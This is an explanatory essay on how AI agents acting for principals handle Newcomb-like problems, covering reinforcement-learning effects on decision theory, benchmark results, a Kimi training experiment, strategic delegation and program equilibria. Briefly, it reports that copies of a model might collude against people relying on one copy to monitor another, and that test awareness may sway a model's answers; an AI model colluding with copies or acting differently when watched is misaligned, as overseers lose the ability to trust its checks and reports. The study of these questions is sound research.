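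Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about one another's goals and errors, and they argue that this is possible because people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An agent could likewise assume that its principal prefers more money to less and can read a table of prizes. Those assumptions would rule out the absurd explanations, but they would not show whether a principal who one-boxes is following EDT well or CDT badly. To settle that, the agent would need an assumption about which choices are errors, and EDT and CDT disagree about this in Newcomb-like problems. An agent that counts Shafir and Tversky's cooperators as confused, for example, is already judging them by CDT.

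### What questions could add

An agent can also talk to its principal and learn reasons that choices alone don't reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. She calls either way, but anyone who could read the procedure that produced the call, and knew what its symbols stood for, could tell the two cases apart.

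People's explanations are a rough substitute for that procedure. Naito and Shirado found that one-boxers often cited the AI's prediction to explain their choice, while two-boxers more often described their choice as independent of it. Schwarz learned what his students thought by discussing a variant with them. An agent could do this systematically. It could ask how accurate the principal thinks the predictor is and whether the choice could affect the boxes, then change the prizes or make both boxes transparent. If the principal has a steady view, the answers would do much to distinguish the three rows of the table.

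Many principals may not have a steady view. In the game-show experiments, the experimenters excluded 244 of 343 people in the first sample and 228 of 320 in the second for not following the instructions or for failing the attention checks or comprehension questions, some of which concerned an unrelated story. The people who passed sometimes gave answers that no theory would suggest. Causal theorists such as James Joyce distinguish the act people should choose from the act they would be glad to learn they had chosen. A two-boxer who had forgotten last night's choice should hope to have taken one box, because that would be a sign of being rich. Yet 56 of the 61 two-boxers in the second experiment preferred to learn that they had taken both.

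Reflection might make a person's view steadier, but it might also create a view the person did not hold before. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about lotteries. Some participants changed their minds after the researchers argued for one of the answers. The order of questions can also change how people describe their own values. About a fifth of decision theorists still take one box in Newcomb's problem, though they have reflected on it more than anyone else.

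By interviewing principals carefully, an agent could probably find out which of them have misunderstood the problem or doubt that the prediction is fixed, and could identify the few who have a considered theory. Everyone else would give an answer that a different wording might have reversed. Whether the agent should be bound by such an answer is a separate question.

It would help if the agent at the well asked what the farmer would want after learning the neighbour's pump setting, and what the farmer wants before learning it. A farmer who would overdraw after learning the setting, whatever it was, but hold back before learning it would be choosing as Shafir and Tversky's players did. The agent would still have to decide whether the farmer was reasoning evidentially or making a mistake.

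## How training gives an AI agent a decision theory

When the farmer gives no usable answer, the agent relies on the decision-making habits it learned in training. Part of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, a person or program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A scoring rule can favour one decision theory even if whoever wrote it was thinking only about water.

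### Scoring the act or the outcome

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, analysed an agent that chooses its acts to get the highest score from an overseer. He uses such "approval-directed" agents as a model of reinforcement learning. The arrangement involves two sets of expectations. The agent has to estimate what score each act will bring, and the overseer, who may not see how things turned out, has to estimate how much good the act did. Either of them can do this in the manner of EDT or of CDT:

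Overseer's score: E[U | *a*, *o*] under EDT, or E[U | do(*a*), *o*] under CDT

Agent's estimate of its score: E[R | *a*] under EDT, or E[R | do(*a*)] under CDT

Here *a* is the act, *o* is anything else the overseer observes, U is the value of the outcome by the overseer's standards, and R is the score.

Take Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes and a predictor that is right 90% of the time. Suppose the winnings go straight into a project that the overseer cares about but cannot inspect, so that the overseer sees only how many boxes the agent took. An EDT overseer then gives these scores:

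One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

A CDT agent takes one box because doing so raises its score, even though it cannot affect what is in the box. A CDT overseer would assume the same chance of a full box whatever the agent did, and would score taking both boxes $1,000 higher, so even an EDT agent would take both.

If the overseer counts the money before scoring, the overseer's decision theory no longer matters. The score is the amount of money, and the overseer learns nothing more about that amount from how many boxes the agent took. The agent then faces the ordinary problem and follows its own decision theory.

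| | Overseer sees only the act | Overseer sees the money |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent, EDT overseer | One box | Both boxes |
| EDT agent, CDT overseer | Both boxes | One box |

Causal and evidential theorists agree that, once the agent has acted, the ordinary conditional expectation is the most accurate estimate of what it won. They disagree only about whether to use that estimate to choose. So an overseer who believes in CDT, sees only the act and grades it accurately will train the agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem, even though CDT recommends taking both. The overseer can train it to take both only by giving scores that misstate the likely winnings. An overseer who has never heard of the dispute and just estimates how well the agent probably did will also reward EDT's choice.

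Someone who rates a negotiation transcript before the deal's outcome is known is roughly like the overseer who sees only the act. A program that sets the agent's reward equal to its profit is closer to the overseer who counts the money. In practice, an overseer may learn from both the act and the outcome, and then the overseer's and the agent's decision theories both matter. For designers who want the overseer's theory to prevail, Oesterheld recommends that the overseer score the act before learning anything new about the world, although this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. His proofs cover single decisions by an agent that already follows CDT or EDT, so they don't show which theory a learning algorithm would produce by itself.

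### Learning from results

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues gave a partial answer for one large family of algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). They studied "value-based" agents, which keep a running estimate of the reward from each act and come to prefer the act with the highest estimate. They put these agents in settings where the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as its act.

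Self-driving cars are an everyday example. Suppose a car picks careful or aggressive driving at random each morning. Other drivers can't tell which it picked, so they treat the car the same way every day, and careful driving does better. Once careful self-driving cars are common and everybody knows they are timid, other drivers cut them off. Careful driving then takes much longer, a delay that the daily comparison could not measure.

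Newcomb's problem works the same way. In their version, the predictor knows the probability *x* with which the agent takes one box, and puts 10 in the opaque box with that probability. The transparent box holds 5. The expected rewards are:

One box: 10*x*

Both boxes: 10*x* + 5

Average over the agent's choices: *x* × 10*x* + (1 − *x*)(10*x* + 5) = 5 + 5*x*

The average is highest when the agent always takes one box. But a value-based agent compares the two acts, and at any given *x* taking both boxes gives 5 more. The agent therefore takes both more often, which lowers *x*, and it ends up with 5 instead of 10.

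Bell and colleagues proved a general version of this. If such an agent keeps trying every act, learns accurate estimates and settles on a policy, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every act the agent takes under it is a best act given that the agent follows that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are those from which neither player could gain by deviating alone, which at the well means overdrawing.

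The theorem does not cover every case. An agent that never tries taking both boxes can go on taking one, because it never learns what taking both would earn. In some problems, the agent never settles on any policy. Other designs might also avoid the result. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a May 2026 paper, cites the theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly and presents a small agent that plans for bad cases in simple Newcomb-like problems.

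### What current models say

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model is trained on a large amount of text, including decades of argument about Newcomb's problem. DTBench, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tests models on decision theory. According to Epoch AI, which publishes the scores, it has 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have right answers, such as what CDT would recommend in a given scenario, and guessing gets 40% of them right. The other 130 are about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would recommend taking one box.

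*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the 407 questions correctly. If a model like this favours one theory, confusion between the theories is unlikely to be the reason.

The original 2024 paper on the dataset found that models with a better grasp of decision theory also tended to agree more with evidential decision theory (EDT). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among the company's recent models. Both understanding of decision theory and agreement with EDT rose when Anthropic let a model reason more before it answered.

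"Agreement with EDT" may be the wrong name for the trend, because FDT recommends the same answer as EDT to most of the attitude questions. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or one of its relatives would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer over CDT's. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose FDT's answer ten times. So FDT fits 100 of the 102 choices, and EDT fits at most 92. But no expert had labelled FDT's answers, so these figures depend on the model's own interpretation of the theory.

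When asked which decision theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory (FDT) in all 100 samples, according to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, an August 2026 study. Fable often added that it preferred LessWrong-style decision theories more generally.

### Training Kimi K2.6 against its copies

That comparison was a side result. The study's main purpose was to test whether rewarding a language model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for defecting against its copies would also change its opinions about decision theory.

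The experimenters wrote 32 short scenarios. In one, two stallholders sell the same goods at a one-day fair, and each must either hold the standard price or slash it. The other stallholder is another instance of the same model reading the same text. These are the points for one stall:

| | Copy holds | Copy slashes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1 | −1 |
| Slash | 2 | 0 |

This is the twin prisoner's dilemma again, and in some scenarios an agent gets 10 points if it alone slashes its price. The prompts never used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the problem. In a published answer from the first step of training, it wavers at length and then holds its price, reasoning that its copy will do whatever it does.

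At each step Kimi wrote 16 answers to a scenario. The experimenters scored every answer by the points its choice would earn, on average, against the other 15. Training then made answers that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose 14 answers hold the price and two slash it:

Hold: (13 × 1 + 2 × (−1)) / 15 = 11/15, or about 0.73

Slash: (14 × 2 + 1 × 0) / 15 = 28/15, or about 1.87

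Group average: (14 × 11/15 + 2 × 28/15) / 16 = 0.875

Training therefore reinforces the two answers that slash. The same happens with any other mix, because an answer that slashes always does better against the rest of its group than one that holds. If all 16 answers agree, every score equals the average and training changes nothing. Yet the average falls as slashing spreads, from 1 when all the answers hold to 0 when all slash.

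In the discussion below the study, one reader called this a catastrophic fault in the training method. Others replied that standard reinforcement learning is supposed to work this way. It improves the model's choice assuming the other copies' choices stay fixed, which is also how CDT evaluates an act. Using raw scores instead of comparing answers with the group average would push the model in the same direction with more noise, so the comparison does not cause the problem. A developer could avoid the problem by rewarding the copies for their combined points, so that two holders earn a higher reward than a holder and a slasher. One participant thought laboratories probably do this already when they train teams of agents.

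Learning to slash prices would not by itself show that Kimi had moved towards CDT, because an EDT agent might slash them too. Suppose the EDT agent has no idea how often it holds its prices in situations like this, so it considers every frequency from 0 to 100% equally likely. Holding would be evidence that it and its copies usually hold, and would raise its estimate of the frequency from one-half to two-thirds, while slashing would lower the estimate to one-third.

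Hold: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3

Slash: 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 2/3

So EDT recommends slashing here. It recommends holding if the agent is sure that it either always holds or always slashes, without knowing which.

Kimi's answers outside the games are better evidence of what changed. Across 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory after training. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The net change of 22 was about 32% of the answers that had originally agreed only with EDT, which implies there were roughly 70 of those among the 130. Only three of the 24 questions on which Kimi moved to CDT were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor, and three were abstract.

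The experimenters have no good estimate of how large this effect would be in practice. They chose a very simple setting and a scoring method that would make any effect easy to detect, and they think it very unlikely that a company would train a commercial model on games so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. More ordinary multi-agent training might push towards CDT much more weakly, though there could also be far more of it. A developer might also easily cancel the effect by training for the attitudes it wanted.

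### Stated theories and actual choices

The published evidence mostly concerns what models say in answer to questions, so a farmer who reads that a model favours FDT can't be sure it will show restraint at the well. Small changes to a question can also change the answers a lot. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi never said yes before training and said yes in 18 of 20 samples afterwards. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it said no all 20 times, both before and after training. LessWrong's users mostly favour cooperating, and in its reasoning the trained model talks itself into agreeing with them.

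A model may also give the answer it thinks the questioner expects. One commenter on the study suspects that models say they prefer FDT because people who bring up such an obscure theory are usually fans of it. In one transcript Anthropic published, Mythos 5 recognised a blackmail problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they argue for refusing to pay, and noted which answer was expected. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its answer.

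The trend in models' stated attitudes is also hard to reconcile with the theory of training. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research has argued that reward-seeking models will probably behave according to CDT, yet more capable models express less sympathy for it. One of DTBench's developers concludes that AI companies are not yet doing much of the multi-agent training that would favour CDT. Another possibility is that models learn to act on one theory while expressing support for another. The Kimi experiment casts some doubt on this, because training that rewarded only the model's choices also changed its opinions. The experiment did not test whether a model that came to endorse FDT would then cooperate with its copies.

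An agent may not act on even a sincere opinion about decision theory when it is busy with a task. The scenario at the fair sets out every payoff and states that the other stallholder is a copy. An agent that manages a pump would have to notice such facts for itself, and many of the agents that Paliskara and colleagues tested with shared resources did nothing. The farmer could better predict the agent's choice at the well by watching it make similar choices, with the same tools and instructions, than by asking it about Newcomb's problem.

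### What a developer might want

Anthropic measures these leanings because they may indicate how future models will deal with their own copies. According to its system card, models inclined towards EDT might cooperate better among themselves, even without contact. This could make it riskier to have one copy monitor another, since the two might cooperate against the people relying on the check, but it could also make it easier for other agents to cooperate with the model. In the card's section on decision theory, Anthropic doesn't name a theory it is aiming for.

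A user may also care about some of these considerations, but they apply to a model across all its users. A farmer whose neighbour runs the same model might welcome an agent that cooperates with its copies, while a farmer whose neighbour's agent has learned to overdraw would get an agent with the same tendency and might find it less useful.

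## Choosing a delegate for its power to commit

In some dealings, a principal gains by sending an agent whose aims differ from the principal's own. Economists call this strategic delegation. For example, the agent that cares most about a farm's own water may not be the farmer's best choice, because the neighbour will respond to the agent it expects to face.

The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he later quoted the book to recall the idea's starting point: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An agent can help a principal make a binding commitment in two ways. The principal can give the agent instructions that are hard to change and let the other side see that they are, or bring in an agent with incentives of its own. In Schelling's example, a driver's threat to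 sue over a minor car accident is not very believable, but an insurance company's threat is, because the company has a reputation to protect in future accidents.

### Two firms and their managers

John Vickers applied the idea to competing firms in 1985, and two papers followed in 1987, one by Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd and one by Steven Sklivas. The standard setting is a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms sell the same product and each decides how much to sell without seeing the other's decision. Suppose the price is 120 − *Q*, where *Q* is the total quantity, and each unit costs 30 to make. A firm that sells *q* while its rival sells *r* earns

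*q* × (90 − *q* − *r*)

which is highest when *q* = (90 − *r*)/2. If both owners follow this rule, each sells 30 units at a price of 60 and earns 900.

Now suppose one owner sends a manager with instructions to act as if each unit cost only 7.5, and the rival knows this. The manager's rule becomes *q* = (112.5 − *r*)/2, while the rival's stays the same. The manager sells 45 units, the rival sells 22.5, and the price falls to 52.5:

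Firm with the manager: 45 × (52.5 − 30) = 1,012.5

Rival: 22.5 × (52.5 − 30) = 506.25

The owner gains because the rival, knowing that the manager will sell a lot in any case, does best by selling less. An owner without a manager could announce a plan to sell 45, but the rival would have no reason to believe it. If the rival did cut back to 22.5, the owner would rather sell 33.75 and earn about 1,139.

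The rival can hire a manager too. When each owner chooses the best instruction given the other's, both tell their managers to act as if the cost were 12. Each firm then sells 36 units at a price of 48 and earns 648. The table shows one firm's profit.

| | Rival uses the true cost | Rival's manager acts as if the cost were 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager uses the true cost | 900 | 576 |
| Manager acts as if the cost were 12 | 1,008 | 648 |

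The owners face a prisoner's dilemma over which managers to send, and the cooperative choice is a manager who maximises profit. If both owners sent tough managers who insisted on selling 45 units, the price would fall to 30 and neither firm would make any profit.

An owner sometimes gains from a delegate that is less aggressive than the owner. Sklivas found that delegation makes firms more competitive when they compete on quantity and more collusive when they compete on price. Suppose each firm's unit sales equal 63 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, and the unit cost is again 30. Owners who set prices themselves charge 41 and earn 242. If both delegate optimally, they tell their managers to act as if the cost were 31.5, and both firms charge 42 and earn 252. The less aggressive managers help because a firm that is slow to cut its price encourages its rival to charge more.

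How far an owner should depart from plain profit maximisation also depends on what the owner knows. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found that owners depart less when costs are uncertain beforehand, and more when the two firms' costs tend to move together.

### Contracts that everyone can see

Delegation left both firms in the quantity example worse off, but it doesn't have to. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) proved that if everyone knows the delegates' contracts, every Pareto optimal outcome of the original game can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium outcome of the game with delegates. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, and nobody relies on a threat they would not carry out.

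The two firms' combined profit is highest when each sells 22.5 units at a price of 75 and earns 1,012.5. Suppose each owner promises the manager a fixed fee if the firm earns at least 1,012.5, and nothing otherwise. The firms cannot earn more than 2,025 between them, so both managers collect their fees only if each sells exactly 22.5 units. Neither manager has a reason to sell more, because extra profit would not raise the fee. An owner can therefore earn more with a manager who is indifferent to extra profit. Other outcomes are still possible, because a manager who cannot reach the target has no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Guaranteeing a unique equilibrium takes more than this simple contract.

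The outcome is efficient only for the players. Customers in this example pay 75 instead of 60, and the managers have in effect formed a cartel without their owners agreeing to one.

Visible contracts can still be useful when the owners can revise them before play begins. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* analyses a Cournot duopoly in which the owners can renegotiate before the contracts become common knowledge. The cartel outcome is then possible, and each owner can secure at least the profit from ordinary delegation, which is 648 with the numbers above.

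### Contracts that the other side cannot see

A counterparty usually cannot see what a user has told an AI agent unless it can read the agent's code and instructions. Katz (1991) showed in *Game-Playing Agents* that, under certain conditions, a hidden contract with a delegate cannot serve as a commitment. The possible Nash equilibria, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy, are then the same with or without delegates.

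In the duopoly, a rival that cannot see the manager's instructions has to respond to what it expects them to be. If it expects the manager to sell 45, it sells 22.5. But then the owner would earn more by secretly telling the manager to sell 33.75. The rival can work this out, so it will not expect 45. The only outcome in which neither owner would gain by secretly changing the instructions is the one where both firms sell 30.

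Katz's conditions are that everyone knows some contract would solve the usual problems between principal and agent, such as slacking, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. For example, a firm might have to pay its sales staff by volume to keep them working. Its rivals could then expect aggressive selling without seeing a contract, so the pay scheme would also commit the firm.

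AI agents do not need a commission to keep working, but the habits they learned in training may have a similar effect. A counterparty can discover those habits by observing other copies of the same model, even if it never sees the user's prompt.

In *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, Koçkesen and Ok (2002) found another gap in the argument. The other side often knows it is dealing with a delegate, even if it does not know the delegate's contract. They illustrate this with a bargaining game. A proposer can make a low offer, keeping $5 and giving the responder $1, or a high offer, keeping $1 and giving $5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept $1, so the proposer makes the low offer.

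Suppose the responder can hire a delegate on one of two contracts. Under the tough contract, the delegate receives a fee only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. Under the weak contract, the delegate receives the fee for accepting either. The proposer sees the delegate but not the contract. Let *t* be the probability, in the proposer's view, that the contract is tough:

Low offer: $5 × (1 − *t*)

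High offer: $1

The proposer makes the high offer if *t* is above 4/5. So the game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires nobody, because the proposer would think a delegate too likely to be weak to make the high offer. In the other, the responder hires a delegate, the proposer assumes the contract is probably tough, and the responder gets $5 minus the cost of hiring.

Koçkesen and Ok argue that the second kind is more reasonable. A weak delegate accepts the same $1 that the responder could have accepted in person, so nobody would pay for one. A proposer who meets a delegate should therefore conclude that the contract is tough. They prove a general version for games in which the players move in turn and one side can delegate. If delegation could bring that side a better outcome and hiring is cheap enough, it delegates in every equilibrium that passes their test for reasonable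 beliefs.

Their inference is weaker when the delegate is an AI agent. It depends on hiring being a deliberate expense with no other purpose, but people use AI agents to save time. A seller who meets one learns that the buyer was busy, but perhaps nothing about how hard the agent will bargain.

The seller might even expect the agent to be soft. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) write in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that people cooperate less with artificial agents than with other people and are keen to exploit them. They warn that if rules require AI systems to cooperate with each user, exploiting those systems may become normal. In the bargaining game, an agent known for accepting any reasonable offer is a visible weak contract and would earn its principal $1.

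### Changing the contract in secret

Koçkesen and Ok assumed that the responder and the delegate could not change their contract once the game had started. Without that assumption, the tough contract does not deter the low offer. If the proposer makes that offer, refusing leaves the responder with nothing, while accepting brings in $1 for the responder and the delegate to share. Both gain by replacing the contract, and a proposer who foresees this will make the low offer. Showing the original contract to the proposer does not help, because the proposer knows that the other two can replace it.

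Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008) showed in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* that commitment can survive if the principal does not know what the other side did. In their version of the bargaining game, the good offer is worth 2 to the responder's side and the bad offer is worth 1. The delegate keeps the payoff from the game but owes the principal 2 after accepting an offer and 0.5 after refusing one. The principal sees whether the delegate accepted but not which offer was made.

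| | Delegate accepts | Delegate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Good offer | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Bad offer | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

The delegate accepts the good offer and refuses the bad one. After a bad offer, the delegate would like to go back to the principal and ask to pay less. But a delegate with a good offer could make the same request, and the principal cannot tell which offer the delegate received. The principal therefore rejects any request to pay less than 2. The proposer expects this and makes the good offer.

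The same ignorance does not help in every game. Suppose two people each choose between venue L and venue R, and get nothing unless they meet. Meeting at L is worth 2 to the person who chooses first and 1 to the other, and meeting at R is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. The second person, the principal, wants a delegate who goes to R whatever happens. To make that worthwhile for the delegate, the contract must charge the delegate 2 for going to R and at least 3 for going to L. If the first person has already gone to L, the delegate can offer the principal a flat payment of 2.5 instead. The principal gains 0.5 by accepting, whatever the first person did, and so has no reason to be suspicious. The delegate then goes to L, and the commitment fails.

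A user who can read the whole negotiation and send an AI agent new instructions at any moment lacks the obstacle that protected the commitment in the bargaining game. The user may control the agent better but get worse offers as a result. The law may also let principals revoke an agent's authority, which has a similar effect.

### Whether the principal intends the divergence

In the quantity example, the owner wants profit but does best with a manager who is not trying to maximise it. Against a rival who runs the other firm in person, a manager who shared the owner's aim would earn 900, while one who acts as if the cost were 7.5 earns 1,012.5. So an agent that shares its principal's aims may serve them worse than an equally skilled and well-informed agent that does not.

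A natural objection is that the manager is still doing what the owner intends. The owner wrote its instructions for the sake of profit and wants it to act as if the cost were 7.5, so the manager is aligned in Christiano's sense.

The objection succeeds for an owner who chose the instruction knowingly, but only if the agent follows the instruction even when doing so plainly costs the owner money. When the manager expects the rival to sell 22.5, the owner would earn more if the manager sold 33.75 instead of 45. An assistant that cared about the purpose of its instructions, as people usually want assistants to, would notice this and sell less. But a rival that expected such an assistant would not have cut its own sales to 22.5.

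The objection also assumes that the principal made a choice. A farmer who uses whatever agent a vendor supplies did not choose how stubborn it would be. If counterparties give way to it, the farmer benefits from a divergence that nobody planned. The farmer might approve after seeing the results, but that is poor evidence of prior intent, since the farmer would presumably have disapproved if the same stubbornness had lost the deal.

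An agent might also work out that its principal would have wanted to send a tough delegate, and act like one. This is updateless reasoning, and it doesn't require a false cost figure. The agent would sell 45 because that was the best policy when the rival was forming its expectations. It would gain only if the rival could foresee its policy. A CDT agent would not do this, because the rival's expectations are already fixed.

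Yet an owner who followed CDT would hire the updateless agent if the rival could see the hiring, because hiring it would cause the rival to retreat. The best delegate for a principal may therefore follow a different decision theory from the principal's own. Even an agent that was certain its principal accepts CDT could not conclude from this that the principal wants it to choose by CDT.

Developers mostly pursue a simpler kind of loyalty. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training language-model agents to protect their principals' strategic interests while sharing information with outsiders, because an honest, helpful reply to a counterparty can still harm the principal. In most bargaining, an agent helps its principal by keeping its instructions private, but if the instructions are meant as a commitment, the counterparty has to see them.

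### People who delegate to artificial agents

Experiments with artificial delegates have mostly tested a simpler form of commitment, in which a person fixes an agent's behaviour in advance and cannot change it once the game starts. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, found that people programmed autonomous vehicles to be more cooperative than they would be if driving themselves. The researchers attribute this to the short-term selfish reward being less salient when people program a vehicle. The study had 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

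*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment using a game about avoiding a shared loss. Each of six players starts with 40 units of money and pays 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. The players keep what they have left if the fund reaches 120; otherwise, they have a 90% chance of losing everything. Some participants played the game themselves, some picked one of five ready-made agents, and some programmed an agent. In a final condition, three people played alongside three agents.

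| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 |
| Six ready-made agents | 13 of 15 |
| Six agents programmed by participants | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the agents worked as commitment devices that kept people from giving in to temptation or reacting angrily when others paid too little. But there were few groups, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Profits were also more unequal when agents played.

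A larger experiment, reported in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable to delegation. It put 460 people in groups of four, and each group had to contribute 80 in total or face a 50% risk of losing everything. When players could choose among five amounts in each round, 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with about half of those that delegated. With three amounts, the success rates did not differ significantly, although the delegating groups contributed more.

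People who delegated made non-zero contributions more often than people who played in person, but their groups often landed well above or below the target. Committing to a program protects a group from anger, but it also stops a person who sees the fund falling behind in round eight from paying more, unless the program allows for it.

Terrucha and colleagues then ran a second game, which participants had not expected, and let the delegators reprogram their agents. People whose groups had failed with delegates raised their contributions much more than those whose groups had succeeded. Among groups that had played in person, those that had failed tended to contribute less in the second game than those that had succeeded. So the delegators' willingness to cooperate did not depend on being unable to change their minds. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people may treat a bad result from an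 agent as a programming mistake rather than a betrayal, or that deciding in advance keeps them calmer.

These experiments test only part of Schelling's idea. Participants chose their agents without showing the programs to one another, so no one could use a program to make the others give way. Any benefit came from people binding themselves against their own later impulses.

Delegation also doesn't reliably make people behave better. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who hired someone to share out money tended to choose whoever would give away the least. Han and colleagues describe experiments in which delegating to machines increased dishonesty, and people preferred agents that would cheat without being explicitly told to. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) notes that an artificial agent may also carry out a dishonest instruction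 that a human delegate might refuse.

In the 2022 experiment, most participants who had delegated said they would rather make the decisions themselves if they could play again, although groups that delegated had succeeded more often. Those who had programmed their own agents were more willing to delegate again than those who had picked one from the list.

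## Counterparties that can simulate or inspect the agent

A tough delegate helps its principal only if the other side can tell that it is tough. With a human delegate, the evidence is usually a contract or a reputation. An AI agent is software, so a counterparty may also be able to read it or run it before dealing with it. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, suggest viewing a language model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its prompt and its sampling settings, which control how random its word choices are. A counterparty with all of these could estimate how likely the agent is to take any given action, but most counterparties have only some of them.

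### Four kinds of access

Reading the code is in principle the most informative kind of access. If the agent is a short script, a reader can work out what it will do in every situation, even ones that have never come up. A large language model is much harder to read. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

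Running a copy avoids this difficulty. The counterparty puts the copy in the situation the agent is about to face and watches what it does. The result is a good guide to how the agent will act in that one situation, provided the copy has the agent's real prompt and cannot tell the test from the real thing.

Often a counterparty can't see the agent's prompt but can guess which public model the agent runs on. It can then query that model as often as it likes. Suppose a seller queries it 400 times with a made-up prompt about buying a bicycle, and the model accepts a price of $300 in 280 of those runs. The seller now knows the acceptance rate to within about five percentage points, but only for the made-up prompt, and the real buyer may have told the agent never to go above $250.

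A track record shows what the agent did in earlier deals, under real prompts and with real money at stake. But it may be short, the earlier deals may have been quite different, and the vendor may have replaced the model since.

Random sampling limits all of these methods. If an agent accepts the same offer 70% of the time, even a counterparty that knows this rate exactly can predict a single answer with only 70% accuracy, unless it also knows the random numbers the agent will use.

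### Programs that read each other

In the extreme case, each side can read the other's code completely. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which the players submit programs that act for them, and each program can read the others before it acts. Suppose the two farmers who share a well both submit this program:

If the other program is identical to this one, restrain. Otherwise, overdraw.

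Both programs restrain, and each farmer gets 50 units of water. A farmer who submitted anything else would face a neighbour who overdraws, and would get at most 30. This makes the pair a program equilibrium, meaning neither farmer could do better by submitting a different program.

The farmers don't need evidential reasoning to get this result. One farmer's choice of program affects what the neighbour's program does, so a farmer who follows CDT also has a reason to submit a program that produces it. But the program has to limit its pumping when the time comes. An agent that reconsidered at the pump, reasoning causally after the other program had read its code, would overdraw, and a competent reader would have seen that in the code.

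Tennenholtz also proved more generally that programs like this can support any outcome the players could reach by acting or randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least the amount the others cannot stop them from getting. At the well, that amount is 30 units. Two programs could therefore sustain an arrangement in which one agent always restrains and the other overdraws half the time, which gives the first agent's farmer 30 units and the second agent's farmer 65.

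Outsiders may also lose. *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* (Szentes, 2009) describes two sellers who would normally compete the price down to 1. Instead, each publishes a contract that sets a high price if the rival has published the matching contract, and a price of 1 otherwise. A customer then pays 8 or 9 for the product they prefer, which is its full value to them.

### Making cooperation less fragile

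Tennenholtz's program cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own, so cooperation is easy to break. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the two programs defect against each other. AI agents with different users would fail the test because their prompts differ.

One fix is to have a program search for a proof instead of comparing texts. FairBot, a program analysed in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. When two FairBots play each other, each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and it is not obvious that either will find one.

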